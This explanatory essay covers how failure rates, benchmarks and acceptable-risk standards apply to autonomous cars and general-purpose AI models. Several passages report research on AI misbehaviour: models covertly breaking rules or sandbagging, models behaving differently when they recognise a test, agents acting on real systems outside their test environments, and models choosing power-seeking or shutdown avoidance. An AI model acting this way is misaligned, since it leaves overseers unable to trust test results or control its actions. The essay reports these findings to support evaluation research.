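A failure rate only has a meaning for a stated mix of inputs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define it as

failure rate = Σ O(x) · e(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. O(x) is the probability that x comes up in use, and e(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Engineers call O the operational profile.

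A self-driving car's operational design domain rules out most inputs, and traffic records give rough probabilities for the rest. A general-purpose model has no such domain, and its failure rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts it receives. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one legal question in 100 and one recipe request in 10,000. If 1% of its users' prompts are legal questions and the rest are recipe requests, it fails about 2 times in 10,000. If a tenants' association puts the same model on its website and half the prompts are legal questions, it fails about 50 times in 10,000.

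The mix of prompts also changes in response to the model, unlike the weather a car drives in. Some users search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and a prompt that works can spread online, so a failure that almost never occurred during testing may be common a week after release.

### When the right answer is open to interpretation

The formula also works only if someone knows the right output. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Joseph Sifakis, who co-wrote the study of four open-source autopilots, argues that this requirement separates language models from autopilots. He calls a system "technical" if a mathematical rule can determine which outputs are correct for any input. Chess programs and autopilots qualify because they work with numbers, but language models don't because a person has to interpret both the question and the answer. He accepts that people can check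 an answer about the capital of France without ambiguity, but holds that test results about bias or fairness have no objective value. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, makes the milder claim that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots and depends on the context.

The distinction is useful, but it applies better to tasks than to systems. A computer can run the code that a language model writes or check its formal proofs, so those tasks have exact rules. A car that relies on cameras has no such rule for recognising pedestrians. Cars are easier to test mainly because a crash is obvious, even if nobody knows which image the software misread. Bad medical advice from a chatbot may cause harm weeks later, when no one connects the harm with the advice.

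Human graders can fill part of this gap, and testers can measure how reliable they are. If two doctors grade the same answers separately and agree on 95% of them, testers can use their verdicts to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to show that a model fails only once in 1,000 answers, because the doctors disagree on about 50 in every 1,000.

Scenario testing is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The autopilot tests made Sifakis doubt the value of testing AI systems only on the hardest cases, and he finds it difficult to imagine any measure of coverage for questions in ordinary language. A tester can list the ways one car cuts in front of another by gap and speed, but no comparable pair of numbers describes the ways of asking for help with a crime.

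### What 10,000 good answers show

Counting failures in a sample of prompts still works for a general-purpose model. If a developer samples 10,000 prompts and finds no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At 100 million prompts a day, that allows up to about 30,000 daily failures.

To claim fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need to run 300 million prompts in a row without a failure. That is three days of the service's traffic, and computers can run tests in parallel, so the amount of testing is a smaller obstacle than it is for cars. Judging the answers is harder. People can't read 300 million of them, so developers use a second model as a grader. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms. If the grader misses half of the real failures, a test with no flagged failures would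 only support a claim of fewer than two failures a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts have the same mix of requests as real use. If the system handled 10,000 recipe requests without a failure, the developer would still not know how well it handles legal questions.

### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators require a numerical certificate based on sampling. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera or typing errors in a sentence. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the failure probability within that range is no higher than δ. Neither tool requires access to the network's internals.

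RoMA takes one input the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies of it. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It then uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would be high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in the same category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

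The estimated failure probability can depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. If the wrong scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and failure means a score above 0.50, the threshold is eight standard deviations above the average. The curve then gives a failure probability of about 6 in 10¹⁶, even if the tester has looked at only 1,000 copies and seen none near the threshold. If one disturbance in 100,000 confuses the network completely, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including no such disturbance. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow region of catastrophic failures could lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

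The certificate also covers less than its name suggests, because gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses one pedestrian in ten could still pass if it reliably recognises the other nine.

As an example, Levy and Perl describe how a developer would certify an automatic braking system to aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. They present it as a proof of concept and give no measurements from a real system. The sampling margin alone seems to put that target out of reach. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from the truth. Even if every sampled image gave a perfect result, 99% confidence would require

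n = ln 100 / (2δ²)

images. With δ at one in a billion, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73 years at a billion images per second. The standard is also a rate per hour, while the tools measure failures per disturbed image, so somebody would have to convert one into the other.

RoMA does better at estimating larger probabilities. On the small collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex verified, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models whose input contained random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, which removes RoMA's formal guarantee. The estimates were still close in one comparison, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. Errors of that size don't matter for a system that works 94% of the time, but they are far too large for one that may fail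 only once in a million uses.

The approach suits a classifier with a narrow job and a fixed list of labels. A chatbot answers in free-form text, so there is no list of wrong labels to score, and Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models among the problems their framework leaves open. They also cite work in which small formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Testers could use the same sampling idea to look for this kind of instability, without claiming to certify the model.

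### Estimating rare answers to one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one good answer doesn't show that the next will be good. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, without any tricks to get round their safeguards. They first took each model's single most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request:

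| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. The Olmo result makes it unlikely that such mistakes explain the whole rise. If the judge errs about equally often on every model, its errors can account for at most 17.9% of requests, so most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen is real.

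Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the same method that speeds up crash tests in simulators, to avoid sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes it more likely to comply. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. They then add up these weights and divide by the total number of samples to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

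With this method, testers can calculate the weights exactly for a language model, because the model supplies the probability of each word it produces, whereas testers of cars have to estimate from records how often a real driver would swerve, and an error in that estimate distorts every weight. But testers need access to the language model's internals to build the unsafe version, and outsiders rarely have that access for commercial models.

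The estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone asks for the same thing in different words.

### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

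Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between prompts. They ask how bad the worst of 100,000 prompts will be if a developer can test only 1,000. For each test prompt they measure the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They then look only at the highest values and extend the trend. They assume that the highest p among n prompts roughly follows

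ln(1/p) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest results. The statistical theory of extreme values says that, under fairly general conditions, the highest results tend towards one of three patterns. The formula follows from only one of these.

Here is a made-up example, in which the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
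|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The exponent falls by a third with each step, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. A developer who stopped at 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful answers, but could have anticipated them from the trend.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results did so 72% of the time. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to see that a danger is growing, but a tenfold error is large for anyone deciding whether a risk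 is acceptable.

These tests were easier than a real release. For each substance, a single model wrote all the prompts from one instruction, so the test and "deployment" prompts had the same mix. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken much more computation. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to the model and users find new applications for it. The method therefore accounts for the difference in scale between a test and a release, but not for the missing operational profile.

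Both methods also require the tester to specify the behaviour in advance. An importance sampler built to find cases where a model gives out bomb recipes won't find cases where it flatters users into bad investments, just as one built to find failures when another vehicle cuts in won't find failures when a child steps out from behind a van.

### What a benchmark score measures

Developers compare language models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a score can miss the property that matters. The paper reports how nine models performed as controllers talking to pilots. One score measured how closely their wording matched a human controller's, and the best result was 0.31 out of 1. Showing the models a sample transcript raised this score for eight of the nine, but a separate judge's ratings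 of their answers didn't improve. The models had apparently learned to sound more like controllers without making better decisions.

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers given the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

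The choice of questions can bias a score in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model scores 80 and another scores 76 on a benchmark of 100 questions, and the two results are independent, the difference has a standard error of almost 6 points. The 4-point gap could easily be luck, and a military test agency would not accept a missile simulation on such evidence.

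*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two statistical checks from social science that can show whether a group of benchmarks measures one ability. The first is convergent validity, which means that scores on several mathematics benchmarks, for example, should rise and fall together across models. The second is discriminant validity, which means that those scores should be more closely related to each other than to scores for other abilities. This second condition is hard to meet if newer models improve at everything at once, because mathematics scores will then also track scores for law and poetry. Neither check can show that doing well on these benchmarks predicts doing well at work.

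Scoring errors can do as much damage as a vague definition. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, so a very high score could partly reflect having memorised the expected solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

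A legitimate disagreement about scoring can also change a result several-fold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon changed several-fold with the scoring rule, and METR did not consider it robust. To see why time horizons are so sensitive, suppose a model's success rate falls by ten percentage points each time the tasks get twice as long. If a stricter rule, perhaps one that rejects solutions exploiting a flaw in the test, lowers the success rate by 20 points at every task length, the horizon halves twice, for example from 16 hours to 4.

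### Models that recognise a test

A combat simulation runs the same way whether analysts are validating it or using it for a study. Language models, however, can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may then behave differently.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

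Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of them, only 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts in the earlier example are evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper limit that testing can put on its failure rate then rises from 3 to 30 in 10,000, or up to 300,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, testing can't set a limit, however many prompts are used.

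It is hard to measure how often models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide a way to measure both how well a model tells test transcripts from real ones and how easily models can spot a particular benchmark, and find that earlier measurements depended on incidental choices. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in results and could change the ranking of models. Instructions that worked well for one model left others close to guessing. Part of what looks like evaluation awareness may therefore be familiarity with another model's style. A model that can pick out tests when asked may not consider the question during ordinary work, so the ability alone doesn't show that its test results are wrong.

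Testers can also misjudge the test environment. In several incidents in 2026, testers wrongly assumed their test environments were closed, and agents acted on real systems outside them.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make tests realistic is to build them from real use, as OpenAI describes in *Deployment Simulation*. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, deletes the older model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements and count how often each kind occurs. These rates serve as a forecast, which OpenAI compares with the same measurements on real traffic after release.

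This method supplies much of what general-purpose models otherwise lack. The recent conversations serve as an operational profile, and the traffic after release serves as a referent. OpenAI tested the method on four models in its GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see any data from real use, just as a missile programme sets its tolerance before the firings.

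The results are promising but rest on few cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* focuses on types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these, in 8 of 11 comparisons, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was, and in 4 of 4 it was closer than a forecast from deliberately difficult prompts. A method no better than the alternative would do at least this well about 11% of the time in the first set of comparisons and about 6% in the second. The clearest gain is in realism, since models in the simulations showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use.

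A replay shows how the new model would answer last month's users, but people will ask for different things once they find that the model can do something new. The earlier turns of each conversation also come from the old model, so a problem that builds up over a long exchange with the new one may not appear. Replay also can't detect very rare behaviour. The website gmagazine puts the limit at one in 200,000 messages, which at 100 million messages a day would leave up to 500 failures of each kind undetected daily. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release* describes replay as an addition to targeted tests and to red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

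The conversations are private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the check. The company that sells the model therefore also holds the data, runs the forecast and evaluates the result.

### Accepting a model for one use

A business can accept or reject a general-purpose model for one stated purpose, much as a military test agency accredits a simulation.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a working system that tests each new version of a customer-service agent on simulated customers before real ones talk to it. The agent can search real help pages, but a stand-in replaces any tool that would change a customer's account. Batches of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes and revealed faulty tool calls and a wrongly configured server. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%, so a batch can be used to reject a bad version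 but not to show that a version is safe. The paper treats the test as a filter before live trials and lists what remains untested, including delays and the effects of real changes to accounts.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* concludes that current models should not direct aircraft, but can help human controllers by drafting routine messages, supporting training simulators or screening recordings. Its tests directly support the conclusion about directing aircraft. The other uses are reasonable suggestions, but the Pentagon's rules would require separate evidence for each. A model that gives plausible but wrong answers might be adequate for training, where an instructor can correct it, but dangerous for drafting messages if a tired controller approves them without reading closely.

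Careful validation can also remove the reason for using a general-purpose model. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) explains how to design validation for a specific business application. It points out that once a company has written down exactly what its system must do and built tools to check it, a smaller language model or a conventional program may do the job more reliably. Switching gives the company more assurance but loses the generality that made the large model attractive.

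### Looking for decisions that hold across many uses

The developer of the general-purpose model still has to decide whether to release it without knowing its uses. It could borrow the idea of exploratory modelling and look for decisions that hold across many plausible mixes of users. Consider two versions of a model with these failure rates:

| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts from people trying to misuse it |
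|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 |
| Version B | 2 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |

Version B fails less often overall if more than about 2.4% of prompts come from people trying to misuse the model. If every failure is equally serious, the developer only needs to know whether the share is above or below that figure to choose the better version. If failures under misuse are ten times as serious as ordinary ones, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

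The researchers who studied rare answers have tried parts of this. Angell and colleagues varied the wording of requests. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of background instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and measured how often it chose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They used multiple-choice questions, and warn that a model's answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. Neither group examined which release decision would hold up under all the variations. To do that, a developer would also have to vary the grader's error rate and the share of tests that the model recognises, since either could reverse the comparison between A and B.

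## How much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect measurement of a system's failure rate, somebody has to decide how much residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptable before releasing it. Regulators, standards bodies and ethics commissions have given different answers, and the same car can be acceptable under one but not another.

### One car under six standards

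Imagine a country of one million people where road crashes kill 100 people a year. A company offers to replace every car with a driverless one, and everyone somehow knows exactly what would happen:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

A regulator could judge these cars against a fixed numerical limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from several industries. Britain's nuclear regulator considers an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The driverless cars would kill 80 people in a million each year, which is below the upper limit but 80 times the lower one. A fixed limit takes no account of what the cars replace, so a strict one would ban them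 and leave more dangerous human drivers on the road.

British safety law requires companies to make risks between two such limits "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company can refuse a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a night-vision camera in each of the country's 500,000 cars would save 20 pedestrians a year, and the regulator values each prevented death at $5 million, for a benefit of $100 million a year. If each camera costs $240 a year, the total is $120 million. This fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to fit the cameras, because $120 million is not grossly more than $100 million. If each camera costs $2,000 a year, the total is $1 billion, and the company could probably refuse. Critics call the principle vague because it doesn't specify where between these figures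 the duty ends.

Other standards compare the new system with what people already use. One requires it to be at least as good as existing systems, as DARPA did with its "equivalent levels of safety". The result depends on which existing system is used for comparison. For example, driverless cars that would cause 80 deaths a year could be safer than human drivers but less safe than a rival's driverless cars that would cause 50.

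Positive risk balance is slightly stricter, because the new system must cause less harm overall than what it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this standard in 2017. Its second rule permits licensing only if a system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", as quoted in *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019). *Positive risk balance* (Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and colleagues, 2022) reports that the European Commission and an international technical report, ISO TR 4804, also call for proof of a positive risk balance. However, the German rule begins by putting the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations, which is hard to reconcile with doubling pedestrian deaths.

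The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification or the technology is inadequate, such as when a camera can't pick out a dark coat at night. In practice, engineers examine one hazard at a time, so a dangerous behaviour is unacceptable even if the car is safe on average.

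The last standard, which is the basis of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, compares the car with a competent and careful human driver. Suppose careful, sober drivers would kill only 60 people a year on the same roads. The driverless cars would then be safer than the average driver but would still fail this standard.

| Standard | Decision on the driverless cars |
|---|---|
| Fixed numerical limit | Accept at 1 death per 10,000 people a year; reject at 1 per million |
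| As low as reasonably practicable | Accept once the maker has added every safety measure it can't justify refusing |
| At least as good as existing systems | Accept if the comparison is with human drivers; reject if it is with the rival's cars |
| Positive risk balance | Accept |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Reject if the pedestrian deaths come from a hazard that the maker could reasonably remove |
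| Competent and careful human driver | Reject |

### Britain's careful and competent driver

British courts already judge human drivers by whether they are careful and competent, a benchmark described in the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The 2024 Act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making driverless vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

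The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), opened on 17 June, contains a draft of these principles. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Ministers expect the full regulatory framework by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

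The draft requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined a measurable one and it would probably delay the cars and their safety benefits.

It also decided against a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, and crash rates vary between types of road. Most of the ten draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and staying within the vehicle's design limits.

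This makes the standard testable before release, but the department is assuming that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can assume that a person who stops for a pedestrian in daylight will recognise one in a Halloween costume, but nobody can safely assume this about a trained vision network. The Act requires ministers to report on the fleet's safety every year, so they may eventually find out whether good behaviour in tests led to fewer deaths.

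Two of the principles would affect the imaginary driverless cars. Under the sixth, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Doubling pedestrian deaths would presumably violate this, although the draft gives no figure for "disproportionate". The tenth requires vehicles to be compared with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. These drivers are a fairer benchmark for good driving than the overall average, but the comparison needs the kind of mileage data that Waymo lacked.

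### The case for early release

A strict standard can also lead to more deaths, because people go on dying in ordinary crashes while developers work to meet it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many more in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that allows driverless cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

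The model projects American road deaths over several decades under 500 different futures. The futures vary in how quickly people switch to autonomous cars, how fast those cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. A central assumption is that autonomous cars improve faster when they drive more miles, so releasing them early speeds up their development.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of futures:

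| | Release at 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this example. Slower learning accounts for only five of the 20 years of delay. The other 15 are the time the cars would take to go from slightly safer to nearly perfect even if they were released early. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend entirely on the claim that cars learn faster on public roads.

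In nearly all the scenarios Kalra and Groves tested, releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the short term than waiting. Waiting did not lead to fewer long-term deaths in any scenario, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

These results depend partly on the model's assumption that the first cars really are 10% safer. Checking this would require about 51 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths, according to a formula that Kalra published with Susan Paddock a year earlier. Waymo's fleet would need about 245 years to cover that distance at its 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week. A regulator who tried to approve cars once they were 10% safer could easily approve some that were more dangerous than human drivers.

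Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car reaches a given level of safety. She thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, and warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles and said this had not influenced the report.

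### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that driverless cars should reduce total harm, but argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this is not enough. One of their objections is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, as in the imaginary country.

Early release could lower the risk for most people, who both walk and ride in cars, but raise it for those who only walk. A supporter could point out that if everyone walked the same amount and rode the same amount, each person's yearly risk of death would fall from 100 in a million to 80 in a million, giving everyone a reason to accept the new cars. But for a person who walks as much as everyone else and never rides in a car, the risk would double from 20 in a million to 40 in a million. Children, disabled people and those who can't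 afford a car may be more likely to be in this position. They would bear extra risk for other people's benefit without having agreed to it.

The regulator usually has more choices than accepting or banning the cars. Suppose the night-vision camera would cut pedestrian deaths back to 20, for a total of 60 deaths, but takes a year to develop. If the cars go on sale immediately, 20 fewer people die in total during that year than if everyone waits, but 20 more pedestrians die. Someone who cares only about the total will release the cars now and add the cameras later, while someone who thinks no group should be put at greater risk to make another safer will wait. Better data can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same figures.

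Koopman and Widen also question which human drivers belong in the comparison. Alcohol or drugs play a part in 28% of American road deaths, and a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old, according to figures in Koopman (2024). Death rates per mile differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania.

Even when we compare the computer with the right drivers, we can credit it with improvements that come from the car. Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars cause 100 deaths, the same people in new cars with automatic emergency braking would cause 70, and the computer driver in those new cars causes 80. The driverless fleet is safer than the traffic it replaces, yet switching on the computer driver adds ten deaths. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a study that found about 11% more crashes with an automated feature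 on than off, where the feature needs constant human supervision. People who buy the new car still end up safer than they were, but they would be safer still driving it themselves.

### Negligence and defects that recur

A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to 40 years of safe driving. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard of care as a human driver and to make the manufacturer responsible for its negligence.

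A utilitarian would argue that a death caused by a broken traffic rule is no worse than one caused by an unavoidable skid, so a regulator should minimise total deaths. That is a reasonable way to choose between fleets, but it doesn't mean the manufacturer should escape liability for a particular death. A government can allow a fleet that halves road deaths and still make the manufacturer pay when one of its cars runs a red light, which also gives the company a reason to fix the fault.

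A known defect can justify a recall even when a product is safe on average. NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can connect with a pattern of harm. American regulators decide whether a risk is unreasonable by considering how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. By that test, Waymo's repeated school-bus violations are a legitimate reason for a recall despite its low crash rate.

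*How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* also counts driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine as a safety failure, even when nobody is hurt. Someone in a burning building may die because the fire engine was delayed, and that death won't appear in the car's crash record.

However, correcting a defect can do more harm than the defect. In the imaginary country, going back to human drivers for a month would cause about 1.7 extra deaths. A defect that kills six people a year would cause an average of only 0.5 deaths in that month. A regulator would do better to ban the cars only from the situation that triggers the defect, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets.

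At launch, nobody has the table of deaths that made these calculations possible. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total is then only a prediction, and that exposing today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones is ethically controversial. They want developers to follow the industry's safety standards before release, because the standards require a search for known kinds of hazard. Following a standard doesn't prove that a car is safe, but regulators can check whether a developer has done so before the cars have driven enough miles to estimate a death rate.

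Supporters of early release can answer that a small fleet limits the damage from a wrong prediction. A thousand cars covering 50,000 miles each would drive 50 million miles in a year. Human drivers would cause about 0.5 deaths over that distance, so even cars five times as dangerous would cause fewer than three. This is a good argument for starting small, but not for putting the same software into a million cars before anyone knows whether the prediction was right.

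The public may demand much more safety than any of these standards requires. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu, Yang and Xu in which people found driverless cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe.

### Capability thresholds for general-purpose AI

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead of stating an acceptable number of deaths. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs additional safety measures. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards before releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies by 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable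 without adequate safeguards.

A capability threshold is easier to apply than a limit on deaths because testers can measure what a model does. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. Two companies could set the same threshold and accept very different risks if one keeps its model behind monitored accounts and the other lets anyone download it.

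Koessler and colleagues found that companies focused on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict or too lax. Regulators also use thresholds based on the computing power used for training, but computing power is an even weaker indicator of risk, and Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to select models that need closer examination.

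In the European Union, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they meet their legal obligations by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree to release a model only if all its systemic risks meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must define these criteria in advance, using measurable levels of capability. A company therefore can't relax the limit after discovering that its model is dangerous, although it can choose a lenient limit at the start.

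A company may set its own limit on risk, but the code restricts its choice of safeguards. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art safety measures, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with something less advanced.

### Putting a number on the risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies also define risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. To use one, a company needs a risk model that connects what its AI can do to the harm that might follow. A very simple one for biological attacks is

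extra deaths per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, p₀ and p₁ are each group's chance of success without and with the AI model, and D is the number of deaths in a successful attack. Suppose ten groups try, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and an attack would kill 10,000 people. An AI model that doubles their chances adds ten expected deaths a year. If the company's limit is ten, doubling a group's chances becomes the capability threshold, and testers can look for signs of it by comparing how well people do on harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model.

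Nobody knows these numbers. If the number of groups could be anywhere from one to 100, and the model could raise their chances by anything from a tenth to tenfold, the extra deaths range from 0.1 to 900 a year. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether the model meets a limit of ten. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

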